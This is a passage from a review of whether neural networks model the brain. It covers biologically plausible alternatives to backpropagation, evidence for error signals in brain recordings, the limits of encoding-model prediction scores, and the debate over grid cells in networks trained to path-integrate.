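So the resemblance to area 7a doesn't depend on backpropagation. This protects the earlier model from the objection that its training was unrealistic, but it also weakens any attempt to infer the brain's learning rule from its neurons. If both rules are about equally likely to produce such units, finding similar cells in a monkey doesn't help decide between them. The result doesn't show that the brain uses the reward rule, and Mazzoni and colleagues say that they didn't design it as a literal model of biological networks.

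Like backpropagation, the reward rule follows a gradient, because the expression p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) x_j is the slope of the average reward with respect to the weight. Mazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that their rule estimates the gradient, while backpropagation calculates it exactly. The experiment therefore shows that how this network gets its gradient makes little difference to the code it learns. It doesn't test whether a rule that follows no gradient, such as plain Hebbian learning, would lead to the same code. Both rules also trained the same architecture on the same kind of input, which may explain much of the agreement.

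Later researchers have made similar swaps on other tasks. *How Attention Can Create Synaptic Tags for the Learning of Working Memories* describes a rule that combines Hebbian plasticity with a network-wide signal of whether the reward was better or worse than expected, and with attentional feedback that marks the units responsible for the chosen action. The tuning of the trained units corresponded to that of neurons in the association cortex of monkeys, but this rule also follows a gradient. *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* applies a more realistic rule to recurrent networks, most of them with 200 units. One version has separate excitatory and inhibitory populations, which also removes a second common objection.

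A single reward signal may not work in large networks. If a thousand units vary at random at the same time, the effect of any one on r is hard to detect among the effects of the others. Whittington and Bogacz note that, under certain conditions, rules of this kind learn slowly and scale poorly with network size. Adding two positions is a small problem, so we can't conclude from success there that the same rule could train something like the ventral visual stream.

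### Approximating backpropagation with local signals

Several proposals keep a separate error for each unit, as backpropagation does, but try to get it there by more realistic means.

**Feedback alignment** avoids weight transport by sending errors back through fixed random weights, which don't have to match the forward ones. The network can still learn because the forward weights tend to adapt to the feedback. For example, if a hidden unit has positive activity and a positive feedback weight, it receives a positive error when the output is too low, and it becomes more active. The forward weight from that unit to the output changes in proportion to the output error times the unit's activity. Both are positive, so the weight increases. Over many examples, the forward weight tends to take the same sign as the feedback weight, which makes the errors the unit receives more useful.

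Feedback alignment can work even when the errors are inexact. According to Max and colleagues, the sign of an error matters more than its size. But feedback alignment performs worse than backpropagation on difficult image-recognition tasks in deep networks, where a poorly aligned error has to pass through many layers. Other rules therefore train the feedback weights to match the forward ones. Feedback alignment also doesn't explain how a neuron keeps its error separate from its ordinary input.

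**Predictive coding** provides the errors through extra units. In the version that Whittington and Bogacz describe, each unit that holds a value x has a partner that holds the difference between x and the value μ predicted for it by the neighbouring level:

ε = x − μ

(This leaves out a scaling factor.) During learning, the network's input is fixed at one end and the correct output at the other. The values in between keep changing until they settle. At that point, the error of unit j is

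ε_j = f′(x_j) Σ_i θ_ij ε_i

where θ_ij is the weight used to predict unit i from unit j. This has the same form as the backpropagation formula, although no unit has carried out a separate backward pass. Each weight then changes in proportion to ε_i f(x_j), the product of the activities at its two ends, which is a Hebbian rule.

Predictive coding isn't identical to backpropagation, because its units settle to values that differ from those of an ordinary forward pass. Whittington and Bogacz show that its weight changes converge to those of backpropagation for certain parameters. Predictive coding still has the weight transport problem, because the same weight θ_ij carries predictions one way and errors the other, so a brain would need two sets of synapses with matching strengths. The exact pairing of value and error units is also hard to reconcile with anatomy, and the method can be slow because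 the network has to settle.

Max and colleagues accept that predictive coding networks can be trained with many areas, but they object that most studies of these networks don't explain how neurons would carry out the calculations, and that the more realistic versions scale worse. They tested two models in which each neuron computes its error in its dendrites, the branches that receive its input. Both did poorly once errors had to pass through more than two areas.

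### A proposed circuit with error neurons

In 2026, Max and colleagues proposed an alternative that gives each area two populations of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Cells in layer 5, one of the deeper layers, represent the stimulus, while cells in layers 2 and 3, nearer the surface, carry errors. Stimulus and error signals travel continuously between areas in opposite directions, so the circuit doesn't need separate phases. A layer 5 cell receives its errors in a different compartment from its ordinary input, so each synapse can learn from the difference between the cell body's voltage and the voltage expected from the ordinary input alone.

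The researchers based the connections between areas on measurements from the visual cortex of macaques, and replaced the exact pairing of value and error units with a looser one. For weight transport, they relied on a published rule that uses random fluctuations in neurons to align the feedback weights with the forward ones. But to save computing time, their simulations set the feedback weights to noisy copies of the forward ones, which assumes that weight transport has been solved.

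In the main test of scaling, networks had to imitate a randomly connected "teacher" network with the same architecture. The proposed circuit matched an artificial network trained with backpropagation, while the models with dendritic errors did worse on the more complex tasks. On the hardest task, with five areas, even backpropagation reduced the error only about tenfold, and training just the last three areas worked about as well. That is an improvement on two areas, but far short of the dozens of layers in many current vision networks.

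The circuit's error cells can send both positive and negative signals, which conflicts with Dale's law, and its neurons have continuous firing rates instead of spikes. Max and colleagues list both as problems for later work. They also found that some networks learned well even though their weight changes pointed up to 90 degrees away from backpropagation's, which complicates the claim that the circuit approximates backpropagation. At 90 degrees, two sets of changes have nothing in common on average. Success on a task is therefore poor evidence that a circuit is doing backpropagation, even when its designers had that in mind.

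In the simulations, the circuit tolerated a lot of variation among representation cells, but a little variation among error cells stopped it from learning. The proposal therefore predicts that adding artificial noise to layers 2 and 3 would disrupt an animal's learning more than adding the same amount to layer 5, which experimenters could test.

### Looking for gradients in human brain recordings

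If the brain carried out something like backpropagation, the errors would be a form of neural activity, and recordings might contain traces of them. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces by fitting encoding models to a network's gradients as well as to its forward activity, which is what these models are normally fitted to.

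They reasoned that backpropagation in the brain should leave three signs:

- A linear mapping from the gradients should predict brain responses to the same images.
- The fit to the gradients should peak later than the fit to forward activity, since errors exist only after the network has produced an output.
- Forward activity should progress from early visual areas to higher ones, and gradients from higher areas back to early ones.

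The brain data came from two existing collections. In one, eight people each viewed 10,000 natural scenes in a high-resolution fMRI scanner, which shows where activity occurs. In the other, four people viewed 22,500 images during MEG, which shows when activity occurs. The main network was a small version of DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels by training a "student" network to match the output of a slowly changing "teacher". Raugel and colleagues repeated the basic analysis on seven other models, including convolutional networks and models trained on images with text.

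Each model's gradients came from a loss that suited it. For a model that had learned to fill in missing parts of images, the loss was its reconstruction error. For models trained to classify images, it was a measure of how well the image matched a caption.

Gradients from all eight models predicted both kinds of recording, so the first sign was present. To check whether gradients improved on predictions from forward activity alone, the researchers compared 300 forward features with a set of 150 forward features and 150 gradient features. The combined set predicted the recordings better, and the improvement was greatest in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared.

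The other two signs were missing. For each brain region that the model predicted well, the researchers found the best-fitting layer of DINOv3 and compared its depth with the region's distance from the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex. For forward activity, the best-fitting layer tended to be deeper for regions farther away (r = 0.35), as earlier studies had found. The gradients should have shown the same trend if each area received the errors for its own part of the calculation, but they showed the opposite trend (r = −0.27), with deep gradients fitting early areas best and shallower gradients fitting higher areas.

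The timing of the gradients was also wrong. The fit to forward activity peaked earlier for shallow layers than for deep ones. The fit to the gradients peaked for all layers at the same time as the fit to the last layer's forward activity. It should have peaked after that, first for the deepest layer and last for the shallowest.

Both spatial trends are weak. Based on the squared correlations, distance accounts for about 12% of the variation in the best layer for forward activity and 7% for gradients. The gradient trend was only just significant (p = 0.04), although a rank-based test gave a clearer result. The missing sequence in time is probably the more convincing failure, but the researchers reduced the MEG recordings to one sample every 33 milliseconds, which might hide a very fast backward sequence. The same recordings did reveal the order of the forward layers, however.

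### What passive viewing can show about learning

The successful predictions are harder to interpret than the failed ones. Backpropagation calculates gradients by multiplying forward activity by errors and slopes, and a linear mapping from forward activity can't reproduce those products. The gradients might therefore predict the recordings better only because they contain information about the image in a form that the forward features lack. Raugel and colleagues suggest that the fit may reflect changes to synapses in higher visual areas, but a region that merely responds to complex image features could also produce it.

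The researchers could help separate these explanations by running a control with gradients calculated from the wrong target, such as the teacher's output for an unrelated image. These gradients would still depend on the input image in complicated ways but would be useless for learning. If they predicted the recordings just as well, the original fit would provide little evidence about errors.

It is also unclear how much the volunteers were learning. They were adults looking at photographs, with a memory task during the fMRI. During the MEG, they kept their eyes still and watched for occasional artificial images. Nobody corrected their perception of the images. If they had little to learn, their brains might have produced few errors to detect, even if they use backpropagation when learning something new.

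The stage of learning may matter. When Raugel and colleagues trained DINOv3 from scratch, the extra predictive power of the gradients rose until 10,000 steps and then declined, while the fit to forward activity kept improving over the 500,000-step run. They propose that the learning signal fades as the student network's output comes to match the teacher's.

The recordings count most heavily against the version of the hypothesis in which the brain has a loss and layers similar to the model's and sends errors down from higher areas after a forward sweep. Other versions make different predictions. For example, the circuit that Max and colleagues propose can run in two configurations. In the one they think more likely for the cortex, higher areas predict what lower areas will receive, and errors travel upwards. Errors also flow continuously in that circuit, so it might not produce a separate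 wave of activity after the forward response. Because the circuit puts error cells and representation cells in different layers of the same area, recordings that can't separate the layers would mix the signals of the two cell types.

Raugel and colleagues say their results don't rule out that such mechanisms are feasible in theory, and they suggest recording inside the brains of animals whose learning an experimenter controls.

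### Error signals in the dendrites of mice

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. Researchers normally don't know whether a particular neuron should become more or less active to improve an animal's performance, so they can't say what its error signal should look like. The team avoided this problem by deciding for themselves which neurons should become more active and which less.

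The experimenters chose eight or ten layer 5 neurons in each mouse and divided them at random into two groups. Activity in one group, called P+, rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other, P−, rotated it away. The mouse received sugar water if it reached the target within 28 seconds. All six mice improved over two weeks, mainly by reducing the activity of the P− neurons.

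Meanwhile, a microscope recorded calcium signals, which indicate activity, near each neuron's cell body and further out along its main dendrite. The two signals usually rose together. For each event, the researchers measured whether the dendrite's signal was larger or smaller than expected from the signal near the cell body.

The dendrites of P+ neurons had relatively large signals when the pattern was moving towards the target and relatively small ones when it was moving away, while P− neurons showed the reverse. This held in all six mice, and also when the researchers looked only at neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations. A single reward signal sent to every neuron, as in the rule of Mazzoni and colleagues, should affect P+ and P− neurons in the same way.

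In a separate group of mice, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on these dendrites. The opposing signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn normally. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, the study's leader, Mark Harnett, calls it the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

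This is much more direct evidence than a correlation with a vision model's gradients, because the experimenters knew what each neuron contributed to the task and also intervened. But in the intervention, inhibitory cells reduced activity in the layer 5 neurons generally, so the mice may have failed to learn for reasons other than the loss of an error signal.

Nearby neurons that didn't control the pattern also showed the opposing signals if their activity was correlated with one of the two groups, which makes the signals look less precisely targeted. Backpropagation would send such a neuron an error only to the extent that it influenced the neurons in control. A signal that followed correlations in the local network might look the same as the ones observed.

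The signals also tracked how fast the error was changing, whereas standard backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues consider their results compatible with target propagation, a related method in which neurons receive a target activity instead of an error. They don't yet know whether the signals come from higher brain areas, neuromodulators such as dopamine, or the local circuit. They also don't know whether one area passes its errors on to the next.

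## What predicting brain recordings does and does not show

Kar et al. judged AlexNet partly by how much activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex it could predict, and Raugel et al. searched for learning signals in much the same way. Both used encoding models, whose scores people often treat as a measure of how brain-like a network is.

### From stimulus to score

Researchers show an animal or a person a set of images and record the response to each image at many sites. A site might be a neuron, an electrode or a voxel, which is a small block of tissue in a brain scan. The researchers then give the same images to a network and record the activity of every unit in one layer.

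This produces two tables with one row per image. Y has a column for each recording site, and X has a column for each unit. The encoding model is a set of weights W that turns X into a prediction of Y. The usual method, ridge regression, chooses the W that minimises

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term adds up the squared prediction errors. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is important because a layer often has more units than the experiment has stimuli. For example, each layer of the language model GPT2-XL produces 1,600 numbers, and researchers have fitted them to brain responses to 243 sentences. Without a penalty, the regression could match all 243 responses exactly, including their noise, and then predict responses to new sentences badly.

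Researchers test the fitted model on images they didn't use to fit it. They correlate the predicted responses with the recorded ones, then correct for noise. A neuron doesn't respond identically each time it receives the same image, so even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1. Researchers use repeated presentations of the same images to estimate the highest possible correlation, called the noise ceiling. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.45 with the responses at a site whose ceiling is 0.75, its corrected score is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

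Brain-Score is an online leaderboard that applies this kind of test to any submitted network. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes some of its tests. For IT, the benchmark uses 2,560 images and recordings from 168 electrodes. It fits the mapping on 90% of the images, tests it on the other 10%, and repeats this ten times. Brain-Score also has similar tests for three earlier visual areas, and a behavioural test of whether the network confuses the same objects as primates do.

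Brain-Score matches each brain area to a single network layer. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* found that units from several layers, often two or three, approximated neurons in the intermediate area V4 better than units from one layer. A network may therefore score poorly because it uses several layers to do what the cortex does in one area.

The approach became popular after a 2014 study by Yamins and colleagues. Its main finding, as Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, was that units in a network trained to recognise objects responded to images much as IT neurons do. Yamins and colleagues had fitted only the final mapping to the recordings, yet their network predicted the neurons better than one trained from start to finish to predict them. This suggested that the demands of object recognition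 had shaped the visual cortex.

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 models and found that those better at categorising objects were also more similar to inferior temporal (IT) cortex. For a few years it seemed reasonable to expect that building better vision systems would by itself produce better models of the brain.

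### Whether more plausible networks score higher

In 2021, Storrs and colleagues reported that a diverse set of networks, once trained and fitted, predicted activity in human visual cortex about equally well. If the prediction score measured biological plausibility, networks built to resemble the brain should do best.

Larger studies have found much the same. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks, including CORnet-S, a recurrent network inspired by the ventral stream, under controlled conditions. CORnet-S did better than the other architectures when training images were scarce, but its lead shrank as the data grew. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) extended the comparison to eight datasets, from electrode recordings in monkeys to brain scans of people. Vision transformers started well behind CORnet-S but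 could overtake it with enough training.

A network with loops and local connections needs less experience to develop brain-like responses, which suggests that some biological constraints help. This could matter a great deal for animals, which don't learn from a million labelled photographs. But if heavily trained networks with and without loops all reach similar scores, a high score is very weak evidence that the brain works like any one of them.

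*Brain hierarchy score*, a 2021 study by Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, measured whether successive layers of a network correspond to successive visual areas. Among 29 networks, those that recognised images better matched the brain's order less closely. Experiments on the networks suggested that a single feedforward path was important for a good match, although the visual cortex has many loops and parallel routes. *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* found that accurate prediction did not require an architecture resembling cortical anatomy or a hierarchy of representations.

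**Plateau or decline.** Researchers disagree about what happens to the scores as networks get better at recognising objects. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted curves to their results, where C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

score for brain recordings = 0.48 − 0.55 C^−0.16

score for behaviour = 1 − 1.4 C^−0.06

| Training computation (operations) | Brain recordings | Behaviour |
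|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

According to these curves, more training would eventually produce a network that makes the same mistakes as a primate but still predicts the activity of the primate's neurons poorly.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks on recordings from IT in two monkeys. They found that the networks most accurate at classifying images predicted the neurons less well than some less accurate ones did. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that, on the Brain-Score data, scores for IT rose until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and then fell. The network at the turning point happened to be recurrent.

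The two groups may disagree partly because they analysed their results differently. The 2025 article traces the best score at each level of accuracy. Gokce and colleagues relate accuracy to scores averaged over many brain regions and datasets, which could hide a decline in IT alone. The 2023 recordings also covered only 14 images per monkey, although each monkey viewed many parts of every image. Either way, object-recognition accuracy is no longer a good guide to which network will predict the brain best.

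As a possible remedy, the researchers in the 2023 study also trained six networks to base their decisions on the parts of each image that people had marked as important. These networks predicted IT significantly better than the best of the others. Self-supervised learning, which some researchers consider more biologically plausible because it needs no labels, made no difference. The researchers concluded that the mismatch came more from the networks' training than from their architecture.

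The mapping and the data used to fit it may affect the score more than the choice of network does. Of everything Gokce and colleagues varied, the number of brain responses used to fit the mapping had the greatest effect. When they tried a more flexible mapping that shares some of its weights across people, the score on one set of brain scans rose from 0.69 to 0.72. By comparison, training a small vision transformer further on brain recordings raised its average score only from 0.529 to 0.535. A score therefore describes a network together with a mapping and a dataset, so comparing scores from studies that used different mappings can be misleading.

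### The dimensionality objection

Such different networks may predict the same recordings because they all give the regression a rich set of features to combine. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) develop this objection in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, part of a dispute over whether training produces grid cells.

They measure richness by effective dimensionality, also called the participation ratio. A network's responses to a set of images vary along several independent directions, and each direction has an eigenvalue e, the amount of variance along it. The participation ratio is

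(Σ e)² / Σ e²

Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 6² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 2. Three eigenvalues of 2 give 6² / (4 + 4 + 4) = 3. Both networks have three directions and the same total variance, but most of the first network's variance lies along one direction. Ridge regression makes less use of directions with little variance, so it can predict better from features whose variance is spread evenly.

A small example shows how richer features can improve a fit without any shared mechanism. Suppose that half of all objects are red and half are round, independently of each other, and that a neuron fires only for objects that are both. A network with one unit for "red" and one for "round" can explain two-thirds of the neuron's variance through a linear mapping. Now add a unit that is active when exactly one of the two properties is present. The mapping

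(red + round − exactly one) / 2

equals 1 for red, round objects and 0 for everything else. The fit is perfect and stays perfect for new objects, yet the network has no unit that detects the combination. Its participation ratio has gone from 2 to 3.

Schaeffer and colleagues point to results from three laboratories that studied navigation in mice, vision in macaques and hearing in people. In all three, prediction scores rose by about the same amount with each doubling of effective dimensionality. They also cite a mathematical theory in which a network can score highly whenever its eigenvalues are suitably related to those of the recorded activity, whether or not the two systems work alike.

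But a correlation between richness and score doesn't show that richness is all that matters. The brain's own activity may be high-dimensional, in which case richness would be a real, if rather general, similarity. There is also evidence against the simplest version of the objection:

- Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between language models and brain scans persisted after dimensionality reduction, and that they were specific to models trained on human language.
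- *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared the layers of language models. Differences in dimensionality did not reproduce the pattern of brain scores across layers.
- *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* examined 162 networks. Those with more of the features that recur across many networks predicted macaque IT better (r = 0.74).
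- Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, removed features related to brain responses from three models that process video, sound and text. This reduced prediction more than removing other features with similar activity did. They had picked those features for their relation to the recordings, though, so some extra loss was to be expected.

A network's particular features therefore seem to matter, as well as their number. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suggest why networks might come to share features. They compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones represented images more similarly to one another. They propose that networks converge on a common statistical model of the world because they all learn from the same world. If brains do the same, a high score reflects a real similarity in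 what the two systems represent. It would still be weak evidence about the brain's architecture, because networks with different architectures and training objectives converge too.

Defenders of encoding models can reply that prediction is a necessary first test. A model that can't predict how a visual area responds to new images is not yet an adequate account of that area, however realistic its neurons are. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* uses prediction this way, to check a model of several visual areas before turning to other methods to find out what those areas respond to. This seems sensible, as long as researchers don't reject a model only because a linear mapping from one layer failed.

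### Confounds in language studies

An influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues compared how well 43 language models predicted brain recordings in three datasets. GPT2-XL did best, and in one dataset it accounted for all the variance not due to noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better. Untrained transformers did surprisingly well too, which led to speculation that the architecture itself makes a network's computations more brain-like.

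*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) and *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same datasets and found that much simpler properties of the text and the recordings could explain most of these results.

The first problem was how the original study divided the data. In one experiment, people read short passages a sentence at a time while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a passage's third sentence might be in the test set while its second and fourth were in the training set. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so a model can do well by predicting that neighbouring sentences produce similar responses.

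To measure this effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a model with no information about language. It assigns similar patterns to sentences that are close together in a passage and unrelated patterns to sentences from different passages. With random splits, this model predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. When they held out whole passages instead, its score necessarily dropped to zero, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed significantly above zero. In the passage data, the new split also nearly reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, so that the middle layers did best instead of the early and late ones.

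Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position within the passage accounted for 98% of what the untrained network could predict in one experiment and 100% in another. They represented each sentence by adding up the network's activity over its words. Each word adds a small positive amount on average, so longer sentences have larger totals. The network also labels every word with its position, and even random labels make sentences at the same point in different passages look alike. These results give no reason to think the transformer architecture is especially brain-like.

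Feghhi and colleagues added features one kind at a time and measured how much of the trained GPT2-XL's predictive power the features accounted for.

| Features included | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| + fixed representations of individual words | 81% | 90% |
| + the sense of each word in context | 86% | 93% |
| + sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

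Most of the match therefore came from features that require almost no understanding of words in context. GPT2-XL explained only 3 to 4% of the variance in the held-out responses, before any correction for noise.

Schrimpf and colleagues had found that transformers that read only from left to right, such as GPT2-XL, predicted the brain better than recurrent models and transformers that also use later words. When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages and used the best method of extracting activity for each model, they found no consistent advantage over either group. Using later words is plainly implausible, because a listener can't use words that haven't been spoken yet, but the models that did so didn't reliably score lower.

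Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, agrees that random splits undermined the original results but warns against extending the criticism to the whole field. Many other groups had already tested their models on continuous stretches of held-out data. The three datasets are also small, with ten, five and five participants, and use fairly unusual materials. Caucheteux and King, who studied about a hundred people, did find that models that were better at predicting the next word also fitted brain activity better. Hadidi and colleagues likewise say that many studies avoid these problems. The confounds therefore weaken particular claims and are a reason not to rely on any score without simple controls.

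Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much stricter standard. To pass, a language model had to predict recordings better than a set of demanding controls, including random features with the same number of dimensions and the model's own features shifted in time. It also had to reproduce patterns shared between brain recordings, lose predictive power selectively when Jia removed a proposed mechanism from its features, and come close to the reliability of the recordings. None of the 146 combined comparisons passed. Many results would have passed under a looser rule, since models predicted better than a basic set of confounds in 196 of the 414 prediction tests.

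This shows how much the conclusion depends on the controls, but it is weaker evidence that language models and brains have nothing in common. Only 35 of the 414 prediction tests gave a positive correlation with the recordings, so most of these encoding models hardly worked. Jia also checked whether the method could detect known similarities. Repeated recordings in one dataset passed the test of shared patterns, but only an artificial signal passed all four tests. A real but modest similarity might therefore fail.

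In the cross-lingual study, language models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, but how surprising each word was didn't explain which model layers predicted it best. The study's narrower interpretation is that the match may mostly reflect word meanings that both models and brains represent, rather than a shared method of processing sentences.

### Inside a model fitted to mouse visual cortex

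Examining the inner stages of a network that predicts neurons' responses very well is one way to find out how much prediction reveals about mechanism. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) does this with a leading model of mouse visual cortex, which was trained directly on brain recordings from mice watching videos rather than on a task.

The model first passes the video through ten feedforward layers that can use up to 12 time steps, which makes this stage a fixed-memory network. A recurrent stage follows, and a readout turns its activity into predictions for individual neurons. Bertram and colleagues tested the model with moving stripes and other drifting patterns, and compared the responses of its units with recordings from the retina and primary visual cortex of mice.

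The feedforward stage looked least like biology because it contained a group of units that stayed strongly active whatever the pattern or its direction of movement, and the retina has no such cells. The recurrent stage was closest to visual cortex. It separated the patterns more clearly, and its activity followed a different time course for each one. Units in the readout formed isolated clusters with almost identical responses within each, whereas responses in the cortex vary smoothly from cell to cell. At the output, the population as a whole was again arranged much like the cortex, but too many individual units responded only briefly.

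The readout seems to produce accurate predictions by combining many specialised features, much as the mapping does in the red-and-round example. Training a model to match a brain area's output evidently doesn't force its intermediate stages to match the stages before that area. This is unsurprising, because nothing in the training required the first stage to behave like a retina.

The result for the recurrent stage is suggestive, but that stage comes after ten other layers, so either depth or recurrence could explain the resemblance. Replacing the recurrent stage with a feedforward stage of similar size would help to separate the two explanations. Bertram and colleagues recommend adding recurrence to the early layers and restricting the features available to the readout. A prediction score alone would not have led them to these biological constraints.

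### The case for controlled experiments

Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers should rely less on prediction and more on experiments that change one property of a stimulus at a time. In ordinary photographs, many properties occur together. Suppose a neuron responds to one of two shapes, a network responds only to texture, and each shape appears with its own texture in 90% of photographs. If the two shapes are equally common, the network's activity will correlate with the neuron's at 0.8. Testing on new photographs won't reveal the problem, because shape and texture occur together in those too. If an experimenter varies the two independently, the correlation falls to zero.

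Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, make the same argument about language models that write out their reasoning. An earlier study found that these models produce more text on problems that take people longer to solve. This correlation could easily arise between two systems that solve problems in entirely different ways, because harder problems could require more steps from both.

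In commentaries published with the 2023 article, Golan and colleagues defended network models by arguing that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, so the failure of some networks doesn't discredit the approach. DiCarlo and colleagues replied that a model of vision must at least be able to process images, and that the field needs a common way to evaluate such models. Controlled experiments are just as useful if both replies are right, because a common evaluation could include them and they are often the best way to find out which of several networks has failed.

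Some networks also pass controlled tests. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* varied the energy of visual stimuli, which affected people and networks in the same way. In both, higher energy appeared to increase the strength of the internal signal and also its variability. According to the study, however, the similarity may come from the stimulus rather than from anything inherent to the network, so even a controlled behavioural match doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

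Prediction and controlled experiments are also easy to combine. Two networks with the same overall score will usually disagree about some images, and those are the most useful images to show an animal. Kar et al. did something similar by selecting images that monkeys recognised much better than AlexNet did. Dunnhofer and colleagues went further and replaced moving objects with moving dots, which exposed a failure that was not detectable from the networks' scores on ordinary videos. Even under good conditions, it is still unclear how often the best-fitting model is the right one. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, which used simulated data from known models, the best-fitting model was sometimes not the one that had generated the data.

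## Grid cells: a claimed emergence tested by thousands of training runs

Whatever its prediction score, a network can resemble a brain by developing units that look like a known type of neuron, even though nobody trained it to imitate that neuron. The hidden units in Andersen and Zipser's network are an example. Researchers call this emergence and often conclude that the task the network was trained on explains why the brain has such neurons. Since 2022, two groups have argued over whether this reasoning works for grid cells, which seem to help animals track their location.

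### Place cells, grid cells and path integration

Place cells, in the hippocampus, typically fire when an animal is in one or two parts of a small enclosure. Grid cells, in the neighbouring medial entorhinal cortex, fire in many places. According to *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance*, these places form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Researchers usually call the lattice hexagonal because each firing location has six nearest neighbours.

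Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module share the same spacing and orientation, but their lattices are shifted relative to one another, so together they cover the whole floor. A rat has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one to the next. A single module can't distinguish two places exactly one spacing apart, but several modules together can. In one dimension, a module that repeats every 3 metres and another that repeats every 4 metres repeat their combined reading only every 12 metres.

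Path integration means working out one's position by adding up one's own movements:

new position = old position + velocity × time step

Path integration takes memory, since velocity alone doesn't reveal where the animal started. Grid cells can keep updating their signal in complete darkness, which is one reason to connect them with path integration. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* attributes their regular spacing to path integration, but suggests that other cells also take part.

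*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews two decades of attempts to explain grid cells. One hand-built model of path integration predicted cells with repeating firing fields before anyone had found them, though it arranged the fields in square lattices. Later modellers arranged neurons on a sheet so that each excited its near neighbours or inhibited those further away. Bumps of activity then form a hexagonal pattern on the sheet, and velocity signals shift the pattern as the animal moves. These models can path-integrate, but their designers chose the connections to produce hexagons, so the models can't explain why hexagons would be useful.

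### The claim that path integration produces grid cells

In 2018, Cueva and Wei, and separately Banino and colleagues, reported that recurrent networks trained to navigate from velocity signals developed grid-like units. Banino and colleagues wrote that such representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". If training on path integration is enough to produce grid cells in a network, path integration might also explain why brains have them.

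Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found problems with both results. Cueva and Wei's lattices were square, and Banino and colleagues' units scored no higher for hexagonal symmetry than smoothed random noise. Sorscher and colleagues got much clearer hexagons from a simpler recurrent network:

r(t+1) = f(J r(t) + M v(t))

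The hidden state r holds the activity of 4,096 units, v is the animal's velocity, and J and M are weights. More weights connect the units to 512 outputs. As the simulated animal wanders around a box 2.2 metres wide, each output has to match the activity of a simulated place cell. The researchers trained the network by backpropagation to find circuits that path-integrate, not to model how rats develop grid cells.

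When f was tanh, which allows negative activity, the units developed irregular patterns. When f was a rectified linear function (ReLU), which turns negative totals into zero, many units developed regular hexagonal lattices. Real firing rates can't be negative, so ruling out negative activity looks like a reasonable biological constraint. The article's first highlight reads "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells", where RNNs are recurrent networks.

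### Training 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, set out to estimate how likely a network trained to path-integrate is to develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, using four recurrent architectures and four activation functions. They also varied the training algorithm, the random starting weights and the rate of dropout, which silences randomly chosen units during training. Finally, they varied the format in which the network had to report its position:

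- Cartesian coordinates, meaning two numbers for x and y;
- polar coordinates, meaning a distance and an angle;
- Gaussian bumps, where each output is most active at its own location and fades smoothly around it;
- a narrow bump minus a wide one, which leaves a peak surrounded by a ring of negative values.

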